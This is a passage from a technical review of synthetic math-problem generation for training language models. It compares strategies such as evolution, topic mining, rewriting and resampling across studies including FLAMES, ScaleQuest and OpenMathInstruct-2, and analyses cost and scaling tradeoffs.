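| Seeded key concepts | Topic mining | 81.7% | 58.7% | 38.6% | 70.9% | 22.4% | 54.5% |
| Few-shot | Other | 81.9% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 70.1% | 23.1% | 53.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewriting | 81.2% | 57.5% | 38.0% | 69.7% | 22.5% | 53.8% |
| Question fine-tuning | Other | 79.0% | 57.5% | 40.5% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 53.8% |
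| Key concepts | Topic mining | 79.2% | 56.2% | 38.6% | 69.4% | 22.7% | 53.2% |
| FOBAR | Rewriting | 80.5% | 55.8% | 37.9% | 69.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| Taxonomy | Topic mining | 77.1% | 56.1% | 40.9% | 67.3% | 21.8% | 52.6% |

The untrained student averages 28.8%. Training with even the lowest-ranked strategy adds almost 24 points, and the best strategy beats the worst by only 4.8 points. MathAgent's same-teacher comparison had a similar spread of 4.3 points. Part of the gain from training probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form, since the untrained student solves 64.2% of GSM8K but only 22.6% of its GSM-Plus variations.

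Seegmiller and colleagues report one score per strategy and test, with no repeated runs or error bars. They saved ten versions of each student and reported the one with the highest average on GSM8K and MATH. Their filtering experiment appears to include a second run of the top strategy, with 150,000 Suggester-Editor problems and the first solution to each. It scored 84.8% on GSM8K and 61.1% on MATH, very close to the 85.3% and 61.0% in the table. This suggests that scores vary little between runs, but it is only one pair of runs on two tests. OlympiadBench scores are less precise, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, because the test has only 675 problems. Differences of less than a point in the average are best treated as ties.

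The first three strategies stand out, and the other nine are hard to tell apart. All three make the solver do more work. Distraction insertion does so without changing the answer, which makes it a form of rewriting, and it beats plain paraphrasing by 2.3 points. Dai and colleagues also found that, in reinforcement learning, harder rewrites helped more than paraphrases. Added difficulty may therefore matter more than the family a method belongs to.

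Training on evolved problems also teaches a student model to ignore irrelevant details almost as well as training on problems written for that purpose. On the GSM-Plus variations that contain such details, students trained with distraction insertion scored 72.4%, and those trained with either evolution strategy scored 72.1%. The other nine methods produced scores between 60.9% and 67.8%. Evolution may help because longer problems with more quantities give a student practice in choosing the relevant ones.

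The taxonomy strategy has the lowest average but the highest CollegeMath score. Its lead over question fine-tuning on CollegeMath is only 0.4 points, or about 11 of the 2,818 exercises. Neither strategy shows the generator a seed, which may explain why both do relatively well on textbook subjects outside GSM8K and MATH and poorly on GSM8K. The comparison between the two key-concept strategies is consistent with this: showing the seed raised scores by 2.5 points on both GSM8K and MATH but left CollegeMath at 38.6%. However, the seeded prompt also included an instruction to match the seed's complexity, which may account for some of the gain.

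### What the ranking leaves out

Seegmiller and colleagues mention WizardMath's version of Evol-Instruct, the best-known evolution method, as a similar strategy, but it is not among the twelve they ran. Suggester-Editor and iterative composing both make problems harder, so their results are not evidence about WizardMath's downward rounds, which make problems easier.

The key-concept strategies are much simpler than KPMath. The generator names a single concept for a seed and writes a problem about it. It doesn't combine concepts from different seeds, which is the central idea of topic mining, and it uses no co-occurrence matrix or quality score. The seeded prompt also includes a misleading worked example, which pairs the concept of selecting items from a larger group with a problem about arranging all seven letters of ELLIPSE. The middling scores of these strategies are therefore weak evidence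 against KPMath or MathScale.

Question fine-tuning is also incomplete, since it is part of a longer process that later improves and filters the problems. It also starts from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, while the other strategies all use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the generator.

Rewriting loses one of its main advantages in this design, because Seegmiller and colleagues did not use the known answers to discard wrong solutions. They kept the first solution to every problem. This treats all the methods equally, but in practice a team using paraphrases would probably check the answers.

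FLAMES also has no run that trains on the unchanged seed problems with new machine-written solutions. In the closest run, a student model trained on the 15,000 human-written problems with their original solutions scored 70.1% on GSM8K and 34.9% on MATH. Its other reported scores exactly match those of a different model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, probably because of a copying error.

### Why FOBAR ranks so low

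FOBAR's low rank is surprising because, when Yu and colleagues tested both methods, FOBAR added 2.3 points to GSM8K accuracy and paraphrasing added only 0.4. In FLAMES, paraphrasing beat FOBAR by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on average.

One reason is that the FOBAR dataset is smaller. The method can only hide numbers that appear in a seed problem, and Seegmiller and colleagues could not get 150,000 different problems out of it, though they don't report how many they got. At 3.8 numbers per problem, GSM8K's 7,473 training problems would yield about 28,000 backward problems, far short of the intended 75,000. The same limit applies to self-verification.

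Filtering the Suggester-Editor data from 150,000 problems to 45,000 lowered the average on GSM8K and MATH from 73.0% to 69.6%. The two backward strategies, FOBAR and self-verification, average 68.2% and 70.3% on the same tests, so they might be close to Suggester-Editor when the datasets are equally small.

The two experiments also differ in what else the student trained on. Yu and colleagues' student had already trained on ordinary problems, and the backward ones added something new. In FLAMES, the student trains on FOBAR problems alone. These all end in almost the same sentence, while the tests consist mostly of ordinary questions. Self-verification problems require the same calculations but have more varied wording, and training on them gives scores 2.1 points higher on average. FOBAR therefore seems useful as a supplement but poor as the only training data.

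### Mixing strategies

If strategies have different strengths, a mixture might do better than any of them alone. Seegmiller and colleagues tested five mixtures, each with 150,000 problems, so adding problems from one strategy meant using fewer from another.

| Mixture | GSM8K | MATH | CollegeMath | GSM-Plus | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggester-Editor only | 85.3% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 75.9% | 25.2% | 57.4% |
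| 90% Suggester-Editor, 10% taxonomy | 84.8% | 60.0% | 41.1% | 74.8% | 24.4% | 57.0% |
| 75% Suggester-Editor, 25% taxonomy | 84.8% | 59.4% | 41.4% | 74.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% |
| 50% Suggester-Editor, 50% taxonomy | 82.9% | 58.8% | 41.6% | 73.5% | 23.7% | 56.1% |
| 50% Suggester-Editor, 25% iterative composing, 25% taxonomy | 84.9% | 59.6% | 40.6% | 74.6% | 25.2% | 57.0% |
| 50% Suggester-Editor, 20% iterative composing, 20% taxonomy, 10% distraction insertion | 85.2% | 60.0% | 41.4% | 74.7% | 26.1% | 57.5% |

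The best mixture, FLAMES Small, beats the best single strategy by only 0.1 points on average. It scores 2.0 points higher on CollegeMath and 0.9 higher on OlympiadBench (about six problems), but 1.0 lower on MATH and 1.2 lower on GSM-Plus. Seegmiller and colleagues chose the mixture by comparing scores on these same tests, which would favour it slightly.

The CollegeMath gain is more convincing because it appears in every mixture. Replacing a tenth of the Suggester-Editor problems with taxonomy problems raised the score from 39.4% to 41.1%, higher than either strategy reached alone. A small share of problems from outside the seeds' subjects seems to broaden a student's skills with little downside. For a team that cares only about GSM8K and MATH, the results favour using the best single strategy for all the problems.

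### ScaleQuest: a generator without seeds

Question fine-tuning is the first stage of the method Ding and colleagues used to build the ScaleQuest dataset. The method gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model was trained on text in which a user's question comes before an answer, it continues with a question of its own. Many of these questions are poor because instruction training rewards a model for its answers, not its questions.

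Ding and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter math models to generate problems, using about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH without their solutions. They made only one pass through the data, to avoid memorisation. As a check, they trained one generator on GSM8K alone and another on MATH alone. The two generators' problems had similar spreads of difficulty, which differed from those of the datasets they had trained on. This suggests that the training brought out an ability the models already had, although two sets of problems can be equally difficult and still copy their sources in other ways.

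The next stage uses preference training to improve the generators' questions. Ding and colleagues had each generator write 10,000 questions, and GPT-4o-mini revised each one to make it either more solvable or more difficult. In one faulty question, an emergency room holds ten survivors, including four men and three times as many women, and the task is to find the number of children. The men and women alone total sixteen, more than the ten survivors. The revised version has as many women as men, which leaves two children.

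Training then makes the revised question $y_w$ more likely relative to the original $y_l$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage began, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may diverge. The loss starts at 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the probability of the revised question and halving that of the original lowers the loss to 0.22.

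The finished generators wrote two million questions. Ding and colleagues removed those not in English (20%), those that a model judged unsolvable (19%) and some that were too easy (9%), which left about a million. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct solved each question five times, and a reward model picked the best solution. The process cost $681 in computing, more than two thirds of it for writing and scoring the solutions.

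Ding and colleagues also found a benefit from mixing problems from two generators. Mistral-7B averaged 49.8% or 50.3% over four tests when trained on 400,000 examples from a single generator, depending on which one was used, and 52.0% when trained on the same number drawn from both. One generator tended to write simple, everyday problems, and the other tended to write harder, more theoretical ones.

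ScaleQuest compared its questions with those in other datasets by having Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct solve all of them in the same way. One of these datasets, NuminaMath, consists mostly of problems written by people. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH, CollegeMath and OlympiadBench.

| Student | MetaMath | Orca-Math | NuminaMath | ScaleQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 36.3% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
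| Llama-3-8B | 35.1% | 36.0% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 50.1% | 50.5% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 59.3% | 59.0% | 62.0% | 62.9% |

Every student model scores highest when trained on ScaleQuest, but ScaleQuest's lead over MetaMath shrinks from 21.3 points with Mistral-7B to 3.6 with Qwen2-Math-7B. The choice of problems seems to matter much less for a model that is already strong in mathematics. Training on NuminaMath's problems gives scores 0.9 to 3.4 points lower than training on ScaleQuest's, so the synthetic questions are at best slightly better than a large collection of mostly human-written ones.

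In another experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, the solutions accounted for roughly three quarters of ScaleQuest's advantage over MetaMath. ScaleQuest led by 14.8 points when the model was trained on about 400,000 examples from each dataset with their original solutions. The lead fell to 3.6 points when the same teacher wrote the solutions for both, even though ScaleQuest then had its full million examples. The extra data made little difference, raising ScaleQuest's average only from 62.1% to 62.9%.

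### Public datasets after new solutions

Seegmiller and colleagues made a similar comparison by having their usual teacher write new solutions for several public datasets. The student is again DeepSeek-Math-7B, and the averages cover the same five tests. FLAMES Large has a million problems in the same proportions as FLAMES Small.

| Dataset | Distinct problems | Average, original solutions | Average, new solutions | MATH, new solutions | OlympiadBench, new solutions |
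|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-Math | 200,000 | 46.1% | 53.8% | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| MetaMathQA | 150,000 | 45.2% | 54.4% | 55.8% | 21.6% |
| MMIQC | 220,000 | 45.4% | 56.5% | 61.5% | 24.4% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 600,000 | 53.5% | 59.0% | 66.4% | 30.5% |
| ScaleQuest | 1 million | 59.6% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| FLAMES Large | 1 million | – | 61.7% | 68.3% | 29.8% |

Scores for the five public datasets span 14.4 points with the original solutions and 6.2 points with solutions from the same teacher. More than half of the apparent difference between the datasets therefore came from the solutions, which agrees with the ScaleQuest experiment. MMIQC gained 11.1 points even though removing repeated problems cut it from a million examples to 220,000.

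The remaining differences largely follow size. The three datasets with 150,000 to 220,000 problems score lowest, and the two public ones with 600,000 and a million score higher. FLAMES Small has 150,000 problems and scores 57.5%, better than all three datasets of similar size. But it also used a newer generator, so this isn't purely a comparison of strategies.

A dataset's performance can be a poor guide to the method it popularized. Suggester-Editor ranks first among the single strategies, but Orca-Math, the dataset that introduced it, ranks last here. Only about a fifth of Orca-Math's problems came from the Suggester and Editor, and the dataset concentrates on grade-school math. Orca-Math scores 84.5% on GSM8K, almost as high as the Suggester-Editor strategy in FLAMES, but trails it by 8.2 points on MATH.

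MetaMathQA provides a partial test of whether rewriting methods work better together. Its 150,000 problems combine paraphrases, self-verification and FOBAR. Training on them gave 85.0% on GSM8K, compared with between 80.5% and 82.7% for the three methods separately in FLAMES. On MATH, however, the combination scored 55.8%, no better than FOBAR alone. MetaMathQA made about twice as many new examples from GSM8K as from MATH, whereas FLAMES aimed for equal numbers, so the choice of seed problems could explain both results.

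NuminaMath is missing from the table because Seegmiller and colleagues tested it only with its original solutions, which gave a score of 52.3%. That score probably understates the quality of its problems. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, new solutions raised the average score of a DeepSeekMath-7B student trained on NuminaMath from 46.9% to 57.1%.

At the same size and with the same teacher, FLAMES Large beats ScaleQuest by 1.7 points. Most of the lead comes from OlympiadBench, where it is ahead by 4.8 points. OpenMathInstruct-2 does slightly better than either on that benchmark. Seegmiller and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other students, and FLAMES Large led by 2.7 points with Mistral-7B, 2.1 with Mathstral-7B, 1.2 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.3 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It led with every student, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. The lead again nearly disappears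 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student that was already the strongest at mathematics.

The abstract of Seegmiller and colleagues' paper reports much larger margins over public datasets: 15.7 points on OlympiadBench, 6.5 on GSM-Plus, 4.5 on CollegeMath and 3.1 on MATH. These match the margins of FLAMES XL, a version with 1.5 million problems, over ScaleQuest with its original solutions. The margins over the best public dataset on each test after the change of teacher are 12.8, 4.9, 5.8 and 1.3 points, in the same order.

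Even these depend on an odd jump in the OlympiadBench score, which rose from 29.8% to 43.3% when the number of problems went from one million to 1.5 million, while GSM8K and MATH scores fell slightly. Going from 150,000 problems to a million had added only 3.7 points on OlympiadBench. Seegmiller and colleagues don't explain the jump, so the results for the million-problem version are a safer guide.

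### Comparisons at earlier stages of training

All of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models*, added synthetic data earlier, during continued pre-training. At this stage a model goes on learning to predict the next token in large amounts of text, and worked math problems are only part of the mixture. Their student was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and they expanded a collection of about 14 million existing problems in four ways:

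- Response diversification asks for two more solutions to the same problem and keeps one with the correct final answer.
- Query expansion turns a problem and its solution into a statement, then writes, solves and checks a new question based on it. This is a form of rewriting, very similar to Ask Me Anything.
- Retrospective enhancement inserts a later step of the solution too early, followed by a signal to go back.
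- Tutorship amplification has a weaker model attempt the problem. A stronger one marks the attempt and, if it is wrong, corrects it from the first error onwards.

The average in the table includes two further tests, based on Chinese school entrance exams.

| Data added | Tokens added | GSM8K | MATH | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| Response diversification | 6.8 billion | 53.0% | 23.2% | 41.3% |
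| Query expansion | 4.8 billion | 51.3% | 23.1% | 42.7% |
| Retrospective enhancement | 5.0 billion | 45.1% | 21.7% | 39.1% |
| Tutorship amplification | 13.9 billion | 64.4% | 35.9% | 50.6% |

Tutorship amplification produced by far the largest gain, although it writes no new problems. It also added two to three times as much text as the other methods. It gained 0.8 points per billion tokens and query expansion gained 0.7, so the two might have been close with equal amounts of data. Query expansion's lead over response diversification comes entirely from the two Chinese tests, one of which has only 235 problems. Chen and colleagues did not test evolution or topic mining, so their results can't confirm the top of the FLAMES ranking. Both studies found that rewriting brings modest gains and that changing the solutions can matter more.

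Chen and colleagues also compared existing easy and hard problems, measuring difficulty by the number of steps in the solution. Fine-tuning on problems with one to three steps gave an average score of 27.0%, and fine-tuning on those with eight or more gave 29.7%. In continued pre-training, the scores were 30.8% and 41.5%. Training on hard problems also helped more on easy test questions, with an accuracy of 35.8%, compared with 27.6% after training on easy problems. The hard set had fewer problems but almost twice as many tokens, so longer solutions may explain part of its advantage. Still, the result is consistent with FLAMES, where strategies that make problems longer and harder did well.

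Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *More Data or Better Data?*, tested datasets under conditions closer to those in which a company trains models. They trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture in which a fifth of the samples came from the new dataset and the rest from an established collection of mathematics and code. To show a benefit, a dataset therefore had to help a model that was already training on plenty of mathematics.

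In one experiment, researchers searched other datasets for problems similar to the MATH problems that the student model had failed. Adding the 75,000 problems they collected lowered MATH accuracy by 1.7 points. They then had a model write new problems resembling the collected ones, and kept those on which two attempts gave the same answer. The new problems raised accuracy by 3.7 points. This is some evidence for generating problems rather than collecting more, but it is unclear from the paper whether the failed problems came from MATH's training set or its test set. If they came from the test set, the student was trained on problems closely resembling its test questions.

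Zhao and colleagues also stress the quality of solutions. They used QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, to write new answers to the questions in NaturalReasoning, an existing collection. Adding these questions and answers to the training mixture raised MATH accuracy by 1.9 points. They compared this only with the mixture without NaturalReasoning, so the gain could come from the questions as well as the new answers. Adding OpenR1-Math, which has 220,000 problems with solutions from a reasoning model, raised accuracy by 9.0 points, but from a baseline of 43.2%, compared with 47.8% in the other two experiments. They report no confidence intervals, and the baselines differ too much for a precise ranking of the datasets.

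Small sets of carefully selected problems had almost no effect in this setting. Adding LIMO lowered MATH accuracy by 0.3 points, and adding s1K lowered it by 0.7. In MathAgent's comparison, the same two sets raised a base model's average by about five points when it had no other added training. A thousand good examples can evidently teach a base model how to answer, but they add little once it has been trained on many thousands of others.

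The two studies seem to disagree about difficulty. Zhao and colleagues sorted data by the length of the reasoning and found no clear connection with the student's improvement, whereas Chen and colleagues found an advantage for problems with more steps. However, Zhao and colleagues give no scores for this experiment, and length is a doubtful measure of difficulty when the solutions come from a reasoning model, which may check a simple calculation several times. In evolved problems, the extra length usually comes from additional steps that the changed conditions require.

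## New problems or more solutions under a fixed budget

FLAMES compares twelve ways of writing new problems, but it doesn't compare them with having the teacher solve the old ones again. New problems seem to help, since MetaMath's accuracy levelled off with extra solutions alone and kept rising with the full mixture. But a new problem takes more model calls than a new solution, because a model has to write the problem before the teacher can solve it. With a fixed number of calls, a team that generates more new problems can generate fewer extra solutions to old ones.

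### Counting the cost in queries

Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, compared three kinds of training data for a student model, Llama 2 7B: more solutions to the seed problems, rephrased problems, and new problems. Each rephrased or new problem had one solution. Llama 3.1 70B generated the problems and served as the teacher. It solved 94.6% of GSM8K's test problems, while the student solved 15.0% before training.

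To get a new problem, Chan and colleagues had the generator write one similar to a seed, solve it step by step and correct any faults it noticed. The problem had to ask for a single number and make sense in everyday life, which ruled out negative payments, for example. The instructions did not ask for a harder problem. In their main experiments, they used no known answers, even for the seeds, so wrong solutions stayed in the data for all three methods.

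They repeated the experiment with 100 seeds, 1,000 seeds and the full training set as seeds (7,500 problems for GSM8K), and trained on 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also ran it on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on Spider, where the task is to turn a question into a database query.

A new solution takes one query to a model. A rephrased or new problem takes two, one to write it and one to solve it, so the three methods use queries in the ratio 1:2:2 per example. This measure is rough because rewording a problem counts as one query, the same as writing, solving and revising a new one, which takes far more text. It also leaves out the compute used for training, even though generating new solutions produces twice as many examples to train on for the same number of queries.

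### When new problems become worth the price

Chan and colleagues list their GSM8K scores by number of training examples. The table below compares the scores at equal numbers of queries instead, so at 10,000 queries it sets 10,000 extra solutions against 5,000 rephrased or 5,000 new problems.

| Seeds | Queries | More solutions | Rephrasing | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 32.0% | 29.4% | 33.0% |
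| 100 | 10,000 | 32.8% | 34.0% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 34.1% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 32.1% | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 41.0% | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 47.5% | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 53.7% | 52.7% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | 47.7% | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| 7,500 | 10,000 | 52.8% | 43.9% | 45.4% |
| 7,500 | 50,000 | 60.5% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
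| 7,500 | 100,000 | 65.8% | 62.5% | 66.5% |

Extra solutions to the seed problems improve the student more than new problems do, until the number of queries per seed gets large. Chan and colleagues call the number of queries divided by the number of seeds the *budget ratio*, and they fitted curves to their scores to find the ratio at which the best choice changes. With 1,000 seeds, it averaged 17.6 over the three tasks, or 17,600 queries. A team could use these for 17,600 extra solutions, about 18 per seed, or for 8,800 new problems with one solution each. Both choices train an equally good student at this ratio, so one new problem with its solution is as useful as two extra solutions.

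The average of 17.6 is only a rough guide. It covers a range from 8 to 26, and the crossover for GSM8K seems to be near the upper end. Training on 10,000 new problems, which took 20,000 queries, gave 48.9%. Resampling gave 47.5% with 10,000 queries and 51.1% with 25,000, so it was probably still slightly ahead at 20,000. With Mistral-7B as the student, however, the crossover on GSM8K came at a ratio of 12. Each score comes from about 1,000 test problems and so has a standard error of around 1.5 points. When two curves run close together, errors this small can move their crossing point a long way.

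With 100 seed problems, generating new problems overtook generating more solutions at between 27 and 51 queries per seed, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 queries in total. With the full training sets, the crossover came at an average of 16.4 queries per seed. As the seed set grows, the crossover takes fewer queries per seed but more in total. On all of GSM8K, generating more solutions still worked better at 50,000 queries, and at 100,000 the difference was too small to matter.

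Having more seeds helped a great deal on its own. With all 7,500 seeds, spending 10,000 queries on extra solutions gave 52.8%. With only 100 seeds, Chan and colleagues needed 100,000 new problems, which took 200,000 queries, to reach 53.5%.

Rephrasing never comes first in the table. It might do better in a pipeline that has solutions to the seed problems, because a rephrased problem could reuse its seed's solution and need only one query. Chan and colleagues mention this possibility but did not use it.

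If the budget is the number of training examples, new problems look much better than extra solutions. With 1,000 seeds, they were already ahead at 5,000 examples (43.0% against 41.0%), and with 100 seeds and 100,000 examples they led by 21.4 points. *MuggleMath* (2023) had reported that on GSM8K, new problems with accurate answers seemed more effective than extra solutions alone as the data grew.

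### How far a seed can stretch

The formula that Chan and colleagues fitted treats synthetic examples as a substitute for additional seeds. With $S$ seeds and $Q$ training examples, it can be written as

$$\text{accuracy} = E - \frac{A}{S^{\alpha}} - \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad D = S + S R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(Q/S)/R^{*}}\right)$$

$D$ is the effective amount of data. It grows with $Q$ but can never exceed $S(1 + R^*)$, so a method with a larger $R^*$ can keep benefiting from the same seeds for longer. The other letters are constants, and $E$ is the highest possible accuracy. For GSM8K, the fitted $R^*$ was 27 for more solutions, 79 for rephrasing and 386 for new problems. By this fit, 1,000 seeds could be worth at most about 28,000 units of data with more solutions and 387,000 with new problems.

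These values are less reliable than they look. On ARC-C, $R^*$ was 53 for more solutions and 11 for rephrasing, although the two methods had similar scores there. The formula also cannot describe a decline in accuracy, but with 100 seeds, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 34.2% to 32.1% as the number of resampled examples rose from 25,000 to 100,000. Before fitting, Chan and colleagues replaced these lower scores with the best score reached with an equal or smaller budget.

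### Who writes the new problems

A cheaper generator would change the cost comparison, so Chan and colleagues tried three smaller ones with 1,000 GSM8K seeds and up to 10,000 examples, keeping Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher. Rephrasing worked about equally well with all of them. For new problems, the student's accuracy at 10,000 examples was about 15% lower with Llama 2 7B as the generator than with the others.

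The two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, did not cause such a drop. The generator can therefore be weaker than the teacher, but it has to be competent at the task, and Llama 2 7B can barely do grade-school arithmetic. Competition problems would presumably require a much stronger generator. Rephrasing only requires the model to preserve a text's meaning, so a team can safely use a small model for it.

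### Evolved problems against resampling

Guo, Tong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about new problems in *When Does Generating More Help?*. Their seeds were the same 1,833 graduate-level, multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated roughly four evolved problems per seed and also served as the teacher. The main student was Qwen2-7B.

When Guo and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training examples, sampling more solutions to the seed problems trained a better student than using the evolved set. The evolved set does better when every problem gets the same number of solutions, but that advantage came from having several times as many examples. Eight solutions to each of about 7,300 evolved problems make roughly 58,700 examples, while the seeds need 32 solutions each to match that.

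For problems written by people, by contrast, adding more problems did about as well as drawing more solutions to the existing ones at small budgets, and better at large budgets. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger pool of science, technology and mathematics questions, with Qwen3-4B as the student. They compared up to 320,000 questions with one solution each against fixed pools of 80,000 and 160,000 questions with several solutions each. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of questions, but only slightly as solutions were added to the fixed pools. At 320,000 examples, the set with one solution per question gave higher accuracy than either fixed pool.

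They also tried to get more out of resampling by lowering the teacher's randomness, giving it different personas, picking the solutions that differed most from each other, or having a model repair wrong attempts. Averaged over all the budgets, the effects on mathematics ranged from a loss of 0.99 points to a gain of 0.35. Repeated training runs with the same data typically varied by about as much, so none of the changes clearly helped.

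### Where the ceiling comes from

Guo and colleagues explain these results with the coverage model behind their resampling curve. In one round of sampling, the teacher writes one solution to every problem. Suppose the solutions in a round show a particular unit of skill with probability $q$. The student misses it in all of $r$ rounds with probability $(1-q)^r$. If seeing a unit once is enough to learn it, and unit $f$ then adds $a_f$ to the test score, the expected score is

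$$P(r) = \sum_f a_f\left[1 - (1-q_f)^r\right]$$

Suppose common units with $q = 0.5$ are worth 40 points in total, rare units with $q = 0.05$ another 40, and units that never appear in these solutions the remaining 20. The score is 22 after one round, 45 after four, 62 after sixteen and 72 after thirty-two. By the sixteenth round the student has seen nearly all the common units, so further progress depends on the rare ones. The score can approach 80 but never exceed it, because sampling never reveals units with $q = 0$.

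Two groups of units give a curve that flattens quickly once the rare group is covered. A power law requires a long tail of ever rarer units. Guo and colleagues assume that, near zero, the density of units (weighted by what they add to the score) is $c\,q^{\alpha-1}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. After many rounds, only units with very small $q$ are still missing, and for those $(1-q)^r$ is close to $e^{-rq}$. The remaining gap to the ceiling $P_\infty$ is then

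$$P_\infty - P(r) \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-rq}\, c\, q^{\alpha-1}\, dq$$

Substituting $u = rq$ moves every $r$ outside the integral:

$$P_\infty - P(r) \approx c\, r^{-\alpha} \int_0^\infty e^{-u} u^{\alpha-1}\, du = A\, r^{-\alpha}$$

The last integral depends only on $\alpha$, and $A$ is that integral times $c$. Rearranging gives the resampling curve, $P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\, r^{-\alpha}$.

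The ceiling is the total value of all the units that could ever appear in this teacher's solutions to these problems. It therefore depends on the problems, the teacher and the student. A better teacher or a new human-written problem can raise it by allowing units to appear that could not before.

An evolved problem could do the same if solving it takes a skill that none of the seeds require. The formula doesn't rule this out, but the experiment is evidence against it, because about four evolved problems per seed did not beat resampling.

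The curve predicts well. Guo and colleagues fitted it to results with up to 16 solutions per problem and used it to forecast the accuracy with 32, for four combinations of teacher and student in both mathematics and physics. The average error was 0.45 points. But a straight line against the logarithm of $r$ has no ceiling, and its error was only 0.54 points. The results therefore don't show clearly where the ceiling is or whether anyone would reach it in practice.

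### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in how the two papers count the budget can't explain their disagreement. Chan and colleagues count a new problem as two queries and still find new problems more effective at large budgets. Guo and colleagues match only the number of examples, which ought to favour new problems, but find no benefit from them. Their largest budget, 32 examples per seed, is also beyond the ratio at which new problems overtake more solutions in Chan and colleagues' results with 1,000 seeds.

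Chan and colleagues did not check answers for either resampled solutions or new problems, whereas Guo and colleagues kept a solution only if a judge model found that it matched the reference answer. Seed questions came with a reference answer. For evolved problems, according to their appendix, Guo and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3.1 to solve the problem internally, make sure that exactly one option was defensible, and output the answer and an explanation with the question. They describe no further check there, so this answer presumably served as the reference. The same model then wrote the solutions, so a mistake that it made both times would pass. The reference answers were therefore reliable for resampling but less so for the evolved problems.

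This probably accounts for little of the difference, because wrong solutions did little harm to the student models in both studies. When Guo and colleagues removed the judge in their physics experiment, the share of wrong solutions rose from 3.3% to 43.2%, and the best score rose by 0.3 points. Chan and colleagues tested answer checking on Spider, using additional solutions and rephrased problems, and found no significant improvement. But neither test included new problems, whose questions can themselves be flawed.

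Subject and difficulty are a more likely cause. Llama 3.1 70B can reliably write grade-school word problems. A sound graduate-level question with one correct option and several plausible wrong ones is much harder to write, and Chan and colleagues' own experiment with Llama 2 7B shows the effect of using a generator that is too weak for its task. The evolution prompt also told DeepSeek-V3.1 to write a simpler question when it wasn't confident of a unique answer, so some evolved problems may have been easier than their seeds. The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be the cause, since new problems also did better than more solutions at large budgets on ARC-C.

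The students also differed. Llama 2 7B started with very little mathematical skill, so it could learn something from almost any new word problem. Qwen2-7B started out stronger, and ScaleQuest's comparison suggests that the choice of problems matters less for students that are already good at mathematics. Chan and colleagues got the same pattern with Mistral-7B, but that model is also weaker than Qwen2-7B.

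The number of new problems per seed may matter most. Guo and colleagues stopped at about four and used the rest of the budget for more solutions to those problems. Chan and colleagues wrote a new problem for every example, which came to 100 per seed in their largest run with 1,000 seeds. The average crossover came at almost nine new problems per seed. Guo and colleagues therefore did not test many new problems with a single solution each, the setup in which Chan and colleagues found the largest gains.

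Neither study varies the number of new problems per seed independently of the number of solutions per new problem, so neither can show the best split between them. They also don't separate the effect of a problem's novelty from the effect of its soundness, for example by having experts correct the new problems before training.

These two results are also little evidence about making problems harder. Guo and colleagues call their method Evol-Instruct, but they prompt the model for a question of similar difficulty in the same subfield, and Chan and colleagues also prompt for a similar problem. Upward evolution, which did best in FLAMES, could fare better against resampling than either result suggests. Topic mining could too, because it combines material from several seeds, while both of these methods start from one seed at a time.

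### More distinct problems at the same data size

*OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du et al., 2025) fixed the training set at 256,000 examples and varied only the number of distinct MATH problems they came from, using 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,500. Each problem had 256 solutions on average in the 1,000-problem set and about 39 in the 6,500-problem set. Llama 3.1 405B generated the solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on them.

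Accuracy on 1,000 held-out MATH problems rose by about 10.5 points between the smallest and the largest number of training problems. Toshniwal and colleagues averaged each score over four training runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. They took the result as a reason to generate new problems. But people wrote all 6,500 problems in the experiment. The result agrees with both earlier studies on the value of human-written problems, but the experiment did not test machine-written ones.

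Their finished dataset has 519,000 new problems made from MATH, with about 17 solutions each, and 7,400 original MATH problems, with more than 300 solutions each. For the new problems, they took the majority answer among 32 attempts as correct. Accuracy on MATH was still rising at the full 14 million examples, but they report no run that uses the same budget on the original problems alone.

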